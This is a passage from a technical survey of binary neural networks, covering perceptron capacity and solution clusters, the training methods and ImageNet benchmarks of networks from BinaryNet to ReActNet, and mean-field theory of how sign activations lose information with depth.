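The number of nearly tight patterns is of order √n, because each of the αn patterns has a chance of order 1/√n of landing that close to zero. Flipping k weights moves the sums by order √k, so about √(nk) patterns could become misclassified, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−c√(nk)). There are at most (en/k)^k ways to choose the k weights. When k is a small fraction of n, that is too few to offset the low chance, so solutions remain isolated out to a distance proportional to n.

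This calculation fixes the weights first and then draws patterns that they satisfy, whereas a typical solution comes from patterns drawn first. In a symmetric variant of the problem, where each sum has to lie between −K and K, the two procedures give nearly the same results, and mathematicians had proved freezing for this variant by 2021. In the original problem the results differ, again because the number of solutions fluctuates so much. Gong and Li dealt with this by letting the number of patterns be random, with a Poisson distribution, which makes certain counts independent of each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 proposed this step.

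Many other random puzzles freeze only above some positive density because each of their constraints involves only a few variables, whereas in the perceptron each pattern imposes a constraint that involves every weight.

### Simple algorithms find solutions anyway

If solutions are isolated, a search that changes a few weights at a time should fail, because each solution is surrounded only by non-solutions. Huang and Kabashima attributed the problem's hardness to this isolation. In *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) compare the landscape to a golf course and report that standard Monte Carlo searches do get stuck. But they note that many other algorithms, some of them very simple, find solutions efficiently.

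*The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) gives the strongest proved guarantee. Its algorithm sets the weights one at a time and never revises them. At step k, it reads the k-th input of every pattern and chooses the sign of the k-th weight before reading any later inputs. It also keeps a running sum for each pattern.

Each choice of sign can raise the running sums by only a limited amount. Sharing this increase equally among all patterns amounts to a majority vote, in which each weight takes the sign that its input has in most patterns. The final sums then average √(2/(πα)) standard deviations above zero. At α = 0.3 that is 1.46 standard deviations, so about 7% of the patterns are still misclassified. Jo and Lee's algorithm instead favours patterns whose sums are lagging, and reserves a last block of weights for those whose sums are still too low.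 It classifies every pattern correctly, with probability approaching 1, at any density below 0.327. They also proved that one-pass algorithms of this kind can't reliably succeed above a threshold somewhere below 0.367, however much computing time they use.

### Rare clusters of solutions

If almost every solution is isolated and isolated solutions are hard to find, the algorithms must be finding a different kind of solution. Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and others proposed in 2015 that the isolated solutions coexist with rare regions that are dense in solutions. They looked for these regions using local entropy, which measures how many solutions lie within a given distance of a reference point. Replica calculations predict regions so dense that nearly every weight setting near the centre is a solution. These regions hold an exponentially small share of all solutions, which is why calculations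 about typical solutions miss them.

Solutions in these regions have to classify their patterns by a wider margin. In the example with 10,001 weights, a pattern whose sum is exactly +1 is misclassified after just over half of all possible single-weight flips. A solution that still classifies every pattern correctly after most single flips therefore can't have any such patterns, whereas a typical solution has about 80.

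In 2019 Baldassi and colleagues took a first step towards proving that dense regions exist in the symmetric variant. They showed that, at low densities, exponentially many pairs of solutions exist at any chosen distance proportional to n, however small the proportion. Their argument is rigorous except for one numerical optimisation. Dense regions require such pairs, but the pairs do not prove that the regions exist. In 2022 Abbe, Li and Sly proved that, at low densities, some solutions form a cluster that stretches almost all the way across the space of possible weights, and that flipping one weight at a time leads from one solution in the cluster to the next. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds solutions in it. Gong and Li's theorem implies that any such cluster contains only a vanishing share of the solutions.

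Two results from 2026 support the other half of the explanation, that algorithms miss the isolated solutions. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a stable algorithm, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly, finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. They also proved that if a stable algorithm almost always finds a solution, that solution is almost never isolated.

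*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves that, for one-pass algorithms like Jo and Lee's, the probability of finding an isolated solution goes to zero at every density. Suppose the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights. Two solutions that share the fixed weights could differ only in the last few, so they would be close together and neither would be isolated. At most one way of completing the weights can therefore give an isolated solution. To find it, the algorithm would have to choose every remaining sign correctly without knowing the inputs still to come.

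### The gap between existence and search

The table lists the main densities for random patterns and binary weights.

| Density α | What happens there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's multistage majority vote finds solutions below this | Proof (1998) |
| 0.1 | An algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou finds solutions up to this | Proof (2025) |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's one-pass algorithm finds solutions below this | Proof (2026) |
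| 0.75–0.77 | The best practical algorithms stop finding solutions | Experiments |
| 0.77–0.78 | The dense clusters break into separate pieces | Replica prediction |
| 0.833 | Solutions stop existing | Proof (completed 2026) |

The practical algorithms include message-passing methods, which have not been proven to work at such densities. The algorithms stop working close to where the clusters should break up, and Stojnic found a similar value, 0.7764, with a different mathematical technique. This agreement suggests, but does not prove, that the clusters set the limit for efficient search. Baldassi and colleagues caution that nobody has directly observed the broken-up clusters at large n, possibly because they are so hard to find.

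Nobody has proved that efficient algorithms must fail between about 0.77 and 0.833, either. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, an efficient algorithm would find a solution whenever one existed. Existing impossibility proofs cover only restricted families of algorithms. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determined the exact limit for a family that includes many gradient-based methods. They express this limit as an optimisation problem, which Li and Schoenbach note must still be solved numerically to get a value for the binary perceptron.

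### From one unit to deep networks

These results carry over to deep networks only in part. Random labels follow no rule, so a unit that fits them has memorised them and can't predict the label of a new pattern. The capacity of 0.833 therefore measures storage, and real data can behave very differently. For example, if the labels come from another binary unit with the same inputs, a solution exists at every density, because that unit's own weights are a solution. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) reports that when patterns are built around a hidden solution, finding a solution can still be hard even though one exists.

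The theory also requires the unit to classify every pattern correctly, which practical training does not. In the example with 10,001 weights, flipping one weight of a typical solution almost certainly causes errors, but only on about 40 of the 5,000 patterns, or 0.8%. So an isolated solution can have many neighbours that are nearly as accurate, and a network trained on real data could stop at any of them.

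No theorem described here covers deep networks, whose hidden units give them many ways to produce the same output. The idea most likely to carry over is that training finds unusual solutions that tolerate changes to their weights. Baldassi and colleagues point to later work that found similar dense regions in multi-layer networks with real-valued weights. In that setting, researchers call the regions flat minima and have used them to explain generalisation.

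## 2015 to 2020: the first deep binary networks

In 2015 a group in Montreal, joined a year later by researchers at the Technion in Israel, showed that gradient descent can often find good binary weights for a deep network, although no theory guaranteed this. They kept a real-valued latent weight behind each binary weight and used the straight-through estimator wherever the network applied the sign function. Their networks came close to the accuracy of full-precision networks on small images, but fell well short of it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2020, changes in network design had narrowed that gap considerably.

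### The training loop

Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), in *BinaryConnect*, made only the weights binary. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, did the same to the activations. Their network, often called BinaryNet, trains on one small batch of examples at a time:

1. Take the sign of every latent weight w to get a binary weight w_b.
2. Run the network forward. In each hidden layer, compute the weighted sums with the binary weights, normalise them, and take their signs as the layer's activations.
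3. Pass the gradient back from the loss. At each sign activation, leave the gradient unchanged if the normalised sum lies between −1 and +1, and set it to zero otherwise.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to each binary weight, and use it to update the latent weight.
5. Clip the latent weight to the range from −1 to +1.

With plain gradient descent, the last two steps are

w ← clip(w − η · ∂L/∂w_b, −1, 1).

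BinaryConnect follows the same loop without the signs in steps 2 and 3. After training, the finished network needs only the binary weights.

Suppose a latent weight is 0.03, so the binary weight is +1, and the gradient is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new latent weight is 0.03 − 0.1 · 0.4 = −0.01, and the binary weight flips to −1. If the latent weight were 0.9, the same step would reduce it to 0.86 and the binary weight would stay at +1. It would take 23 such steps to flip it.

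Clipping limits how long a flip can take. A latent weight of 5 gives the same binary weight as a latent weight of 1, but would need 126 of these steps to change sign instead of 26.

The rule in step 3 is the straight-through estimator with a clipping range. Courbariaux and colleagues found that letting the gradient through for large sums made the results significantly worse. Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, justify the rule by supposing that each unit picks its sign at random, with probability (r + 1)/2 of +1 for a normalised sum r between −1 and 1. The average output is then exactly r, so its slope is 1 within that range and 0 outside it, where the output is constant. In a wide layer, the randomness should largely cancel in the next layer's sums, so the rule uses only the slope of the average. However, most of their networks use the ordinary sign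 function, which has no randomness to average over.

### Why rounded weights alone are not enough

Storing latent weights takes up memory during training. If only the binary weights were kept, rounding to the nearest value after every update would erase small steps.

Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. The gradient above moves a binary weight of +1 to 0.96, which then rounds to −1 with probability 0.02 and to +1 with probability 0.98. No step is lost on average, but the method trains deep networks badly. Li, De and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Training Quantized Nets*.

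Gradients from small batches are noisy. Suppose three quarters of them push a weight towards +1 and one quarter push it towards −1, all with size 0.4. With stochastic rounding and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight leaves +1 with probability 0.25 · 0.02 = 0.005 per step and leaves −1 with probability 0.75 · 0.02 = 0.015. In the long run it spends 75% of its time at +1, the better value. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 divides both probabilities by ten, so the weight switches less often but still spends 75% of its time at +1.

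A latent weight adds up the pushes before anything flips. In this example it climbs to its upper limit of 1, and from there it would take 26 more pushes down than up to change the sign. The binary weight would have the wrong value in fewer than one step in a trillion. (One later view is that latent weights are only a form of inertia, and not really weights.)

Li and colleagues proved the first half of this argument in general. As the learning rate shrinks, the long-run distribution of weights under stochastic rounding approaches a fixed distribution that gives every setting a positive probability, so the weights never concentrate on good settings. They do concentrate under ordinary gradient descent, which is why people lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

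Their guarantees for latent weights are weaker. For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, both methods approach the minimum to within an error that depends on the grid spacing. If the loss is also quadratic, the latent weights converge to the exact minimum, but their signs may not settle, because a tiny disturbance can still flip the sign of a weight that converges to zero.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues made the weights of the convolutional layers binary and kept the activations and the final linear layers in full precision. Convolutional layers slide small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour images in ten categories.

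| Weights kept during training | CIFAR-10 test error | ImageNet test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision throughout | 7.12% | 36.04% |
| Latent weights behind binary ones | 8.21% | 52.11% |
| Binary only, stochastic rounding, large batches | 16.77% | 77.68% |
| Binary only, stochastic rounding | 20.56% | 88.86% |
| Binary only, rounding to nearest | 21.88% | 91.07% |

Rounding to nearest never changed any convolutional weights in the CIFAR-10 network, so the network reached its 21.88% error with its initial random filters, followed by layers that did learn. Stochastic rounding lowered the error by only 1.3 percentage points, although it changed nearly 40% of the weights. Assigning every weight at random would have changed 50%, while training with latent weights never changed more than 20%.

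Larger batches average the gradient over more examples, which makes it less noisy. This helped stochastic rounding, as the theory predicts, but closed only part of the gap.

### Near parity on small images

The first results looked very good. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The two BinaryNet rows come from separate implementations, and the second set activation signs at random during training.

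| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, no regulariser | 1.30% | 2.44% | 10.64% |
| BinaryConnect | 1.29% | 2.30% | 9.90% |
| BinaryNet, first version | 0.96% | 2.80% | 11.40% |
| BinaryNet, second version | 1.40% | 2.53% | 10.15% |

These comparisons favour the binary networks. The full-precision baseline used no regulariser (a technique to prevent overfitting). Dropout, a common regulariser that randomly switches off units during training, reduced the full-precision network's MNIST error to 1.01%. The BinaryNet with a 0.96% error also used dropout, and it had 4,096 units per hidden layer compared with the baseline's 1,024, which gave it 16 times as many weights between hidden layers.

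Courbariaux and colleagues also reported a lower error for BinaryConnect on CIFAR-10, 8.27%, from a version that chose the signs of its weights at random during training. They tested that version with its real-valued weights, so the figure is not the error of a binary network.

Li and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because they trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images). On four architectures, binary weights raised the error by 0.55 to 2.39 percentage points, which is still a small loss for a 32-fold reduction in the size of each weight.

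### The gap on ImageNet

Hubara and colleagues tested BinaryNet on two standard image classifiers. The binary AlexNet ranked the right category first for 41.8% of images, compared with 56.6% in full precision. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell further, from 71.6% to 47.1%, which they attribute to its small number of weights.

Hubara and colleagues also could not bring the binary networks' training error close to zero, and it stayed near the error on new images. The main problem was therefore fitting the training data rather than generalisation. Keeping the weights binary but using two-bit activations raised AlexNet's accuracy to 51.0%.

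**Scale factors.** In XNOR-Net, Rastegari and colleagues replaced each filter W, a list of n weights, with αB, where B is a list of signs and α is a positive number. They chose the pair that minimises the squared error

‖W − αB‖² = nα² − 2α ΣWᵢBᵢ + ΣWᵢ².

For any positive α, the error is smallest when ΣWᵢBᵢ is largest, which happens when each Bᵢ has the same sign as Wᵢ. The sum is then Σ|Wᵢ|, and setting the error's derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = Σ|Wᵢ|/n, the mean absolute weight. For the weights (0.4, −0.3), α is 0.35 and the squared error is 0.005. Without the scaling factor, the squared error would be 0.85.

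AlexNet with binary weights and full-precision activations scored 56.8%, slightly above the full-precision network's 56.6%. But the same change reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.3% to 60.8%. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 12 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 61 million. Making the activations binary as well reduced accuracy to 44.2% for AlexNet and 51.2% for ResNet-18.

The order of operations made a large difference. Networks of the time usually pooled after the activation function, for instance by keeping the largest value in each small patch of the image. If the values are only −1 and +1, the largest value in almost every patch is +1. Rastegari and colleagues moved the normalisation and the sign function before the convolution and the pooling after it, which raised AlexNet's accuracy from 30.3% to 44.2%.

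XNOR-Net reported a lead of 16.3 percentage points over BinaryNet on AlexNet, but the comparison used its own re-run of BinaryNet, which scored only 27.9%. Hubara and colleagues reported 41.8% for BinaryNet, which reduces the lead to 2.4 points. XNOR-Net also kept its first and last layers in full precision, whereas Hubara and colleagues made both binary, so the scale factors may not account for all of the remaining difference.

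**Shortcuts.** A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 32 binary channels adds up 288 products of −1 or +1. The sum can take 289 different values, and the next sign reduces them to two. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-Real Net*, kept this information by adding a shortcut around every binary convolution:

x_next = x + norm(conv(sign(x))).

The real-valued x goes straight to the next layer, and the binary convolution only adds to it. ResNet already had shortcuts, but each one skipped two layers. In the comparison below, networks in the same column have the same number of filters, and the full-precision versions use a clipped linear activation function.

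| Shortcuts | 18 layers, binary | 18 layers, full precision | 34 layers, binary | 34 layers, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 64.2% | 2.6% | 57.1% |
| Around every two layers | 45.7% | 67.5% | 49.0% | 67.9% |
| Around every layer | 56.4% | 68.0% | 62.2% | 69.7% |

The deeper binary network was almost useless without shortcuts, which fits later theory about how sign activations lose information with depth. The extra depth improved accuracy once every layer had a shortcut around it. Shortcuts also helped the full-precision networks, but far less.

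The architecture accounted for only half of the improvement. The 18-layer Bi-Real Net reached 32.9% accuracy when trained with BinaryNet's original method, and three changes to the training raised this to 56.4%. One of these, starting from a trained full-precision network with clipped activations, gave 37.4% on its own. Another, a triangular surrogate derivative (2 − 2|r| for r between −1 and 1), gave 36.8% on its own. A still closer approximation to the sign function raised the final accuracy only from 56.40% to 56.46%.

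The most effective single change, which gave 40.5% on its own, was to scale the binary weights to match the latent weights during training. Where normalisation follows a convolution, multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by 10. Latent weights in this network averaged about 0.1 in size, while the binary weights had size 1, so the gradients were about ten times too small. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the signs by the mean absolute latent weight during training. They dropped the factor afterwards, which did not affect the output. This suggests that XNOR-Net's scale factors may also have helped mainly by correcting gradients.

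Liu and colleagues describe Bi-Real Net as 10% more accurate than XNOR-Net, but that is a relative figure. For the 18-layer networks, the difference is 5.2 percentage points.

**Shifted activations.** A small shift in a layer's inputs can change many signs. Adding 0.1 to the values −0.3, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.3 turns the second one positive, although a full-precision network would hardly be affected. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *ReActNet*, let training choose the threshold for each channel i:

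output = +1 if x > αᵢ, and −1 otherwise.

Here αᵢ is a learned threshold, unrelated to XNOR-Net's scale factor. They also added a real-valued activation function between layers, with learned shifts and a learned slope for its lower part. Together, these changes add only four parameters per channel.

ReActNet's baseline was MobileNetV1, a compact network designed for phones, with its specialised convolutions replaced by ordinary binary ones and shortcuts added. This baseline scored 61.1%. The learned shifts and slopes added about 7 percentage points. Training the network to reproduce a full-precision network's output probabilities, instead of just the correct labels, added about 1 more. The final network scored 69.4%, 3.0 points below its real-valued counterpart.

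| Binary network | Architecture | Binary accuracy | Full-precision accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryNet (2016) | AlexNet | 41.8% | 56.6% | 14.8 |
| BinaryNet (2016) | GoogLeNet | 47.1% | 71.6% | 24.5 |
| XNOR-Net (2016) | AlexNet | 44.2% | 56.6% | 12.4 |
| XNOR-Net (2016) | ResNet-18 | 51.2% | 69.3% | 18.1 |
| Bi-Real Net (2018) | ResNet-18 | 56.4% | 69.3% | 12.9 |
| Bi-Real Net (2018) | ResNet-34 | 62.2% | 73.3% | 11.1 |
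| Bi-Real Net (2018) | ResNet-152 | 64.5% | 76.5% | 12.0 |
| ReActNet (2020) | Modified MobileNetV1 | 69.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |

The gaps in the table are not strictly comparable because the architectures and training recipes differ. ReActNet is as accurate as a full-precision ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 was not the best full-precision network of its time.

### What makes the training work

**Batch normalisation** subtracts the mean of each unit's sums over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. All the networks above depend on it, because the clipped straight-through rule blocks the gradient when a sum falls outside the range −1 to +1. If a unit has 4,096 random inputs of −1 and +1, its sum has a standard deviation of 64. Only about 1% of such sums fall in that range, so the rule would block almost every gradient. After normalisation,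 about 68% fall in that range if the sums follow a bell curve. In a trained network, normalising a sum and taking its sign is equivalent to comparing the sum with a fixed threshold, so normalisation adds very little computation.

The choice of optimiser matters more in binary networks than in ordinary ones. *An Empirical study of Binary Neural Networks' Optimisation* (Alizadeh, Fernandez-Marques and colleagues, ICLR 2019) tested the techniques in common use. Plain gradient descent generally failed. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, worked only with careful tuning and many more passes through the data. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that it is crucial to adapt each weight's step size using its recent squared gradients, as the optimiser Adam does. In BinaryConnect's tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, Adam had an error of 10.47% and plain gradient descent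 11.45% when both used learning rates scaled to each layer's initial weights.

*How Do Adam and Training Strategies Help BNNs Optimization?* (2021) attributes Adam's advantage to the way it handles the zero gradients that the clipped rule produces. Weights feeding into units with large sums receive almost no gradient and stop moving. Adam divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so even small gradients can get these weights moving again. Adam is not essential, however. Bi-Real Net started from a trained network, corrected the scale of its gradients, and used gradient descent with momentum instead.

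**The learning rate** in plain gradient descent without clipping matters only relative to the size of the latent weights, because only their signs affect the output. Multiplying the learning rate and every latent weight by the same positive number leaves the binary network unchanged. In the earlier example, a latent weight of 0.3 and a learning rate of 1 would have produced the same flip as 0.03 and 0.1. Quist, Li and van Gemert (2023) study this problem in *Understanding Weight-Magnitude Hyperparameters in Training Binary Networks*.

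Weight decay normally discourages large weights by shrinking all weights slightly at each step. In a binary network, it pulls the latent weights towards zero, where they flip sign more easily, but it can't make the binary weights smaller. Li and colleagues found that even a small amount of weight decay made BinaryConnect worse, and Bi-Real Net was trained without it.

Clipping is less settled. Alizadeh and colleagues found that clipping gradients and weights slows early training and helps only near the end. They suggest starting with the unclipped straight-through estimator and switching to the clipped version later. They hypothesise that clipping adds noise, which helps the late search for better weights. Hubara and colleagues did nearly the opposite. They widened the gradient range after training, trained again, and gained 1.5 percentage points on AlexNet. *Learning to Train a Binary Neural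 Network* (2018) reports that the usual limit of 1 is too wide for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and limits between 0.5 and 0.75 work better. The best choice probably depends on the network and the rest of the training recipe.

Alizadeh and colleagues also warn against early stopping, the common practice of ending training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving. Binary networks often reach their best accuracy long after it seems to have levelled off.

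**The first and last layers** usually stay in full precision. An image has only three colour channels, so the first layer often accounts for little of the computation, and the last layer directly produces the category scores. BinaryNet showed that even the first layer can use binary weights. It splits each 8-bit pixel value into its bits, computes a sum with binary weights for each bit position, multiplies the eight sums by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and adds them. Most later designers judged that the savings were not worth the loss of accuracy, although none of these papers measures that loss separately.

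Keeping the last layer at 32 bits uses a good deal of memory. ResNet-18 has about 0.5 million weights in its last layer and 11.2 million in its convolutions. In the 18-layer Bi-Real Net, the last layer's weights take up about 16 of the 33.6 megabits. The whole network is 11 times smaller than the full-precision version, whereas it would be 32 times smaller if every weight were binary.

### Where binary vision networks stand

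A better training scheme raised ReActNet's accuracy to 70.5% in 2021 without changing the architecture, and a larger ReActNet had already reached 71.4%. Larger binary networks have since scored higher. Binarising the weights and activations of a standard ResNet-18 still lowers its accuracy by several percentage points.

Much of the progress came from using real numbers again in parts of the network. Bi-Real Net and ReActNet pass real values along their shortcut connections, and *FracBNN* (2020) identifies the floating-point input layer as ReActNet's main limitation. Most of the weights and multiplications in such networks are binary, but some of their other computations are not.

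The efficiency of binary networks also depends on how one counts operations. ReActNet needs 87 million operations per image if 64 binary operations count as one floating-point operation. On the phone processor that Bannink and colleagues analysed, the ratio was closer to 10 than to 64. Binary vision networks are now workable on small devices with suitable hardware and software, but 8-bit networks remain the usual choice.

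## 2016 to 2019: how sign activations lose information with depth

Without shortcuts, the binary ImageNet network with 34 layers was far less accurate than the one with 18. The sign function causes part of the problem, according to theory published between 2016 and 2019. In a network with random weights, as at the start of training, a few layers of sign activations are enough to give two nearly identical inputs quite different activations. After about ten layers, the activations retain almost no information about how similar any two inputs were.

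### Following two inputs through a random network

The method comes from Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. It is a mean-field analysis, a physicists' term for replacing the details of many interacting parts with averages. One feeds two inputs to the same random network and compares the weighted sums they produce in each layer. The correlation between the two lists of sums is

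C = Σ hᵢh′ᵢ / √(Σ hᵢ² · Σ h′ᵢ²),

where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the sums of unit i for the first and second input. C is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In a wide layer, C hardly depends on the particular random weights drawn. Each sum adds many independent random terms, so the two sums of any one unit are a pair of normal variables with correlation C. The next layer's correlation then depends only on C, the activation function, and the variances of the weights and biases. Poole and colleagues found that this theory closely matched simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer.

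### The map for sign activations

Two normal variables with correlation C are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(C)/(2π), and both negative with the same probability. A sign unit therefore gives the same output for both inputs with probability 1/2 + arcsin(C)/π, and different outputs with probability 1/2 − arcsin(C)/π. The product of its two outputs is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the average product is the difference between these probabilities. Without biases, this average is also the correlation between the sums in the next layer:

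C′ = (2/π) arcsin C.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, derived this map for normally distributed weights. Stamatescu, Fuss and colleagues (2019), in *Critical initialisation in continuous approximations of binary neural networks*, derived the same map for random weights of −1 and +1. The maps match because the sums are normally distributed in both cases.

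The table applies the map repeatedly to three pairs of inputs.

| Pair | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.915 | 0.735 | 0.525 | 0.038 |
| Very similar | 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.728 | 0.519 | 0.347 | 0.024 |
| Loosely similar | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.216 | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.006 |

The first pair starts out 100 times closer than the second, but this delays the decline in its correlation by only one layer. After ten layers, the three correlations differ by at most 0.032. In a layer of 1,000 units, the correlation between two unrelated lists of signs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.032, so the three pairs are hard to tell apart.

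### Why small differences grow

If C is slightly below 1, say 1 − ε, then arcsin C is about π/2 − √(2ε), and the map gives

C′ ≈ 1 − (2/π)√(2ε).

A difference of 0.01 becomes 0.09, which is 9 times as large, and a difference of 0.0001 becomes 0.009, which is 90 times as large. The magnification grows without limit as the difference shrinks, so the slope of the map at C = 1 is infinite.

The square root comes from the jump in the sign function. Suppose a small change in the input shifts each sum by about δ standard deviations, which lowers the correlation between the old and new sums by about δ²/2. A sign unit flips only if its sum was within about δ of zero, so the share of units that flip is proportional to δ. Each flip changes the output by 2, however small δ is, so the correlation between the old and new outputs falls in proportion to δ. In a layer of smooth units, every output changes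 by an amount proportional to δ, so the correlation falls in proportion to δ².

For example, suppose two inputs produce lists of signs that differ in only one of a layer's 1,000 units. The correlation between the lists is 0.998, and on average about 20 of the 1,000 units in the next layer will differ. In the following layers the number rises to about 91, 195 and 291, and it approaches 500, where the two lists agree only by chance.

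Each further layer takes another square root, so after L layers a tiny difference ε has grown to roughly ε^(1/2^L), apart from constant factors. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects the set of inputs that give a particular output value, for infinitely wide random networks whose inputs lie on a sphere. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, a smooth activation function makes this set a curve, with dimension 1. Step activations make it a fractal of dimension 2 − (1/2)^L, which is 1.5 after one layer, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three. As the dimension approaches 2, the set comes close to filling the sphere. A real network has finitely many units, so its boundaries consist of finitely many flat pieces and are rough only down to a certain scale.

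### The ideal slope is out of reach

At the other end of the map, near C = 0, arcsin C is almost equal to C, so each layer multiplies the correlation by 2/π, or 0.64. Three layers leave about a quarter of it. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, measure this kind of decay with a depth scale,

ξ = −1/ln χ,

where χ is the slope of the map at the value towards which the correlations converge. Over ξ layers, the distance to that value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. For sign activations, ξ is 2.2 layers.

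Signals travel furthest when χ is 1, because ξ is then infinite. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, designers can set χ to 1 by adjusting the variance of the weights. If the weights are small, the slope at C = 1 is below 1 and all inputs gradually become alike. If the weights are large, the slope is above 1 and similar inputs move apart. Poole and colleagues call these the ordered and chaotic phases. On the boundary between them, differences between inputs neither shrink nor grow exponentially, and correlations can survive to any depth.

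Rescaling the weights can't help a sign network without biases, because the sign of a sum doesn't depend on its size. Adding random biases makes things worse, because a bias adds the same amount to a unit's sum for every input and so makes the inputs look more alike. If the biases have the same variance as the rest of the sum, the map becomes C′ = 1/2 + arcsin(C)/π. Any correlation between two inputs that starts between 0 and 1 then converges to 0.79, where the map's slope is 0.52. Blumenfeld and colleagues proved that no choice of weight and bias variances gives a sign network a slope above 2/π.

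They also showed that no quantised activation function, however many levels it has, can give the map a slope of 1 at the value where correlations settle. Any step in the function produces the same square-root effect, which makes the map infinitely steep at C = 1. Identical inputs stay identical, so the map passes through (1, 1) and must lie below the line C′ = C just to the left of that point. The map starts on or above this line at C = 0, so it must meet the line at some C below 1, where the correlations settle. Because the map curves upwards, its slope there must be less than 1, since a slope of 1 would keep it on or above the line all the way to C = 1.

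Stamatescu and colleagues found that a network with random binary weights and tanh activations can reach a slope of 1, so the binary weights are not the obstacle.

Random rounding doesn't help either. Hubara and colleagues had justified the straight-through estimator by imagining units that choose their signs at random, which amounts to adding noise to each sum before taking its sign. With noise, even identical inputs produce different activations. Blumenfeld and colleagues showed that, without biases, the map for the activations becomes (2/π) arcsin(C/B), where B is 1 plus the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the sums. If the sums have variance 1 and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and +1, B is 4/3, and the slope at zero falls from 0.64 to 0.48. Schoenholz and colleagues found a similar limit in tanh networks with dropout, where even a very low dropout rate kept them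 from training networks with more than about 100 layers.

### More levels allow more depth

Quantised activations never reach a slope of 1, but they get closer as the number of levels increases. For a symmetric staircase function without biases, the slope at C = 0 equals the squared correlation between a sum and its rounded value. Adding levels reduces the rounding error, which brings this correlation closer to 1.

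With three levels, for example, a unit outputs −1, 0 or +1 depending on whether its sum lies below −g, between −g and g, or above g. If g is measured in standard deviations, the slope is

χ = e^(−g²) / (π · P),

where P is the probability that a sum exceeds g. Setting g = 0 gives 2/π, as for the sign function. The best choice is g ≈ 0.6, which gives a slope of 0.81 and more than doubles the depth scale, from 2.2 to 4.7 layers.

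Blumenfeld and colleagues calculated the best slope numerically for evenly spaced staircases with different numbers of levels N. They fitted a power law to the results:

ξ ≈ ½ (N + 1)^1.82.

The exponent is slightly below 2 because extra levels have to cover a wider range of sums as well as make the steps finer. In the search, unevenly spaced thresholds did no better than evenly spaced ones.

The estimate of maximum depth from the depth scale ξ is based on experiments. Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. They had no explanation for the factor of six. Applying the same factor to quantised activations gives a maximum of about 3(N + 1)^1.82 layers.

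| Levels | Bits | Predicted maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | 37 layers |
| 4 | 2 | 56 layers |
| 8 | 3 | 164 layers |
| 16 | 4 | 521 layers |
| 256 | 8 | about 73,000 layers |

The formula is meant for large N and overestimates the depth limit when there are few levels. For sign activations it gives 22 layers, whereas six times the exact depth scale is 13. With three levels it gives 37 layers, compared with 28 from the exact depth scale. At 8 bits, the limit is far beyond the depth of any ordinary network.

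### The experimental check

Blumenfeld and colleagues tested the prediction by training fully connected networks on MNIST, with 2,048 units per layer and up to 220 layers. They used the clipped straight-through estimator for the backward pass. In one set of runs they kept ten levels and varied the size of the initial weights, and in another they varied the number of levels.

After 1,600 training steps, test accuracy was high in networks with up to about 4ξ layers. After 16,000 steps, networks deeper than about 6ξ still hadn't learned. In a separate test with three levels, every 40-layer run failed within 20,000 steps. The ten-level networks could be trained to the greatest depth when their initial weights were the size the theory recommends. At that size, their predicted maximum is 236 layers, slightly more than the deepest network in the experiment, so these runs did not test the limit.

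The failures might instead have come from surrogate gradients vanishing or exploding on their way back through so many layers. In smooth networks, the slope χ governs both the forward signals and the gradients. This is not so in quantised networks, because the true gradient is zero and the surrogate is defined separately. Blumenfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the ten-level runs with a surrogate derivative scaled to keep the gradients at a steady size. The results barely changed, which suggests that the main problem was the loss of information in the forward pass.

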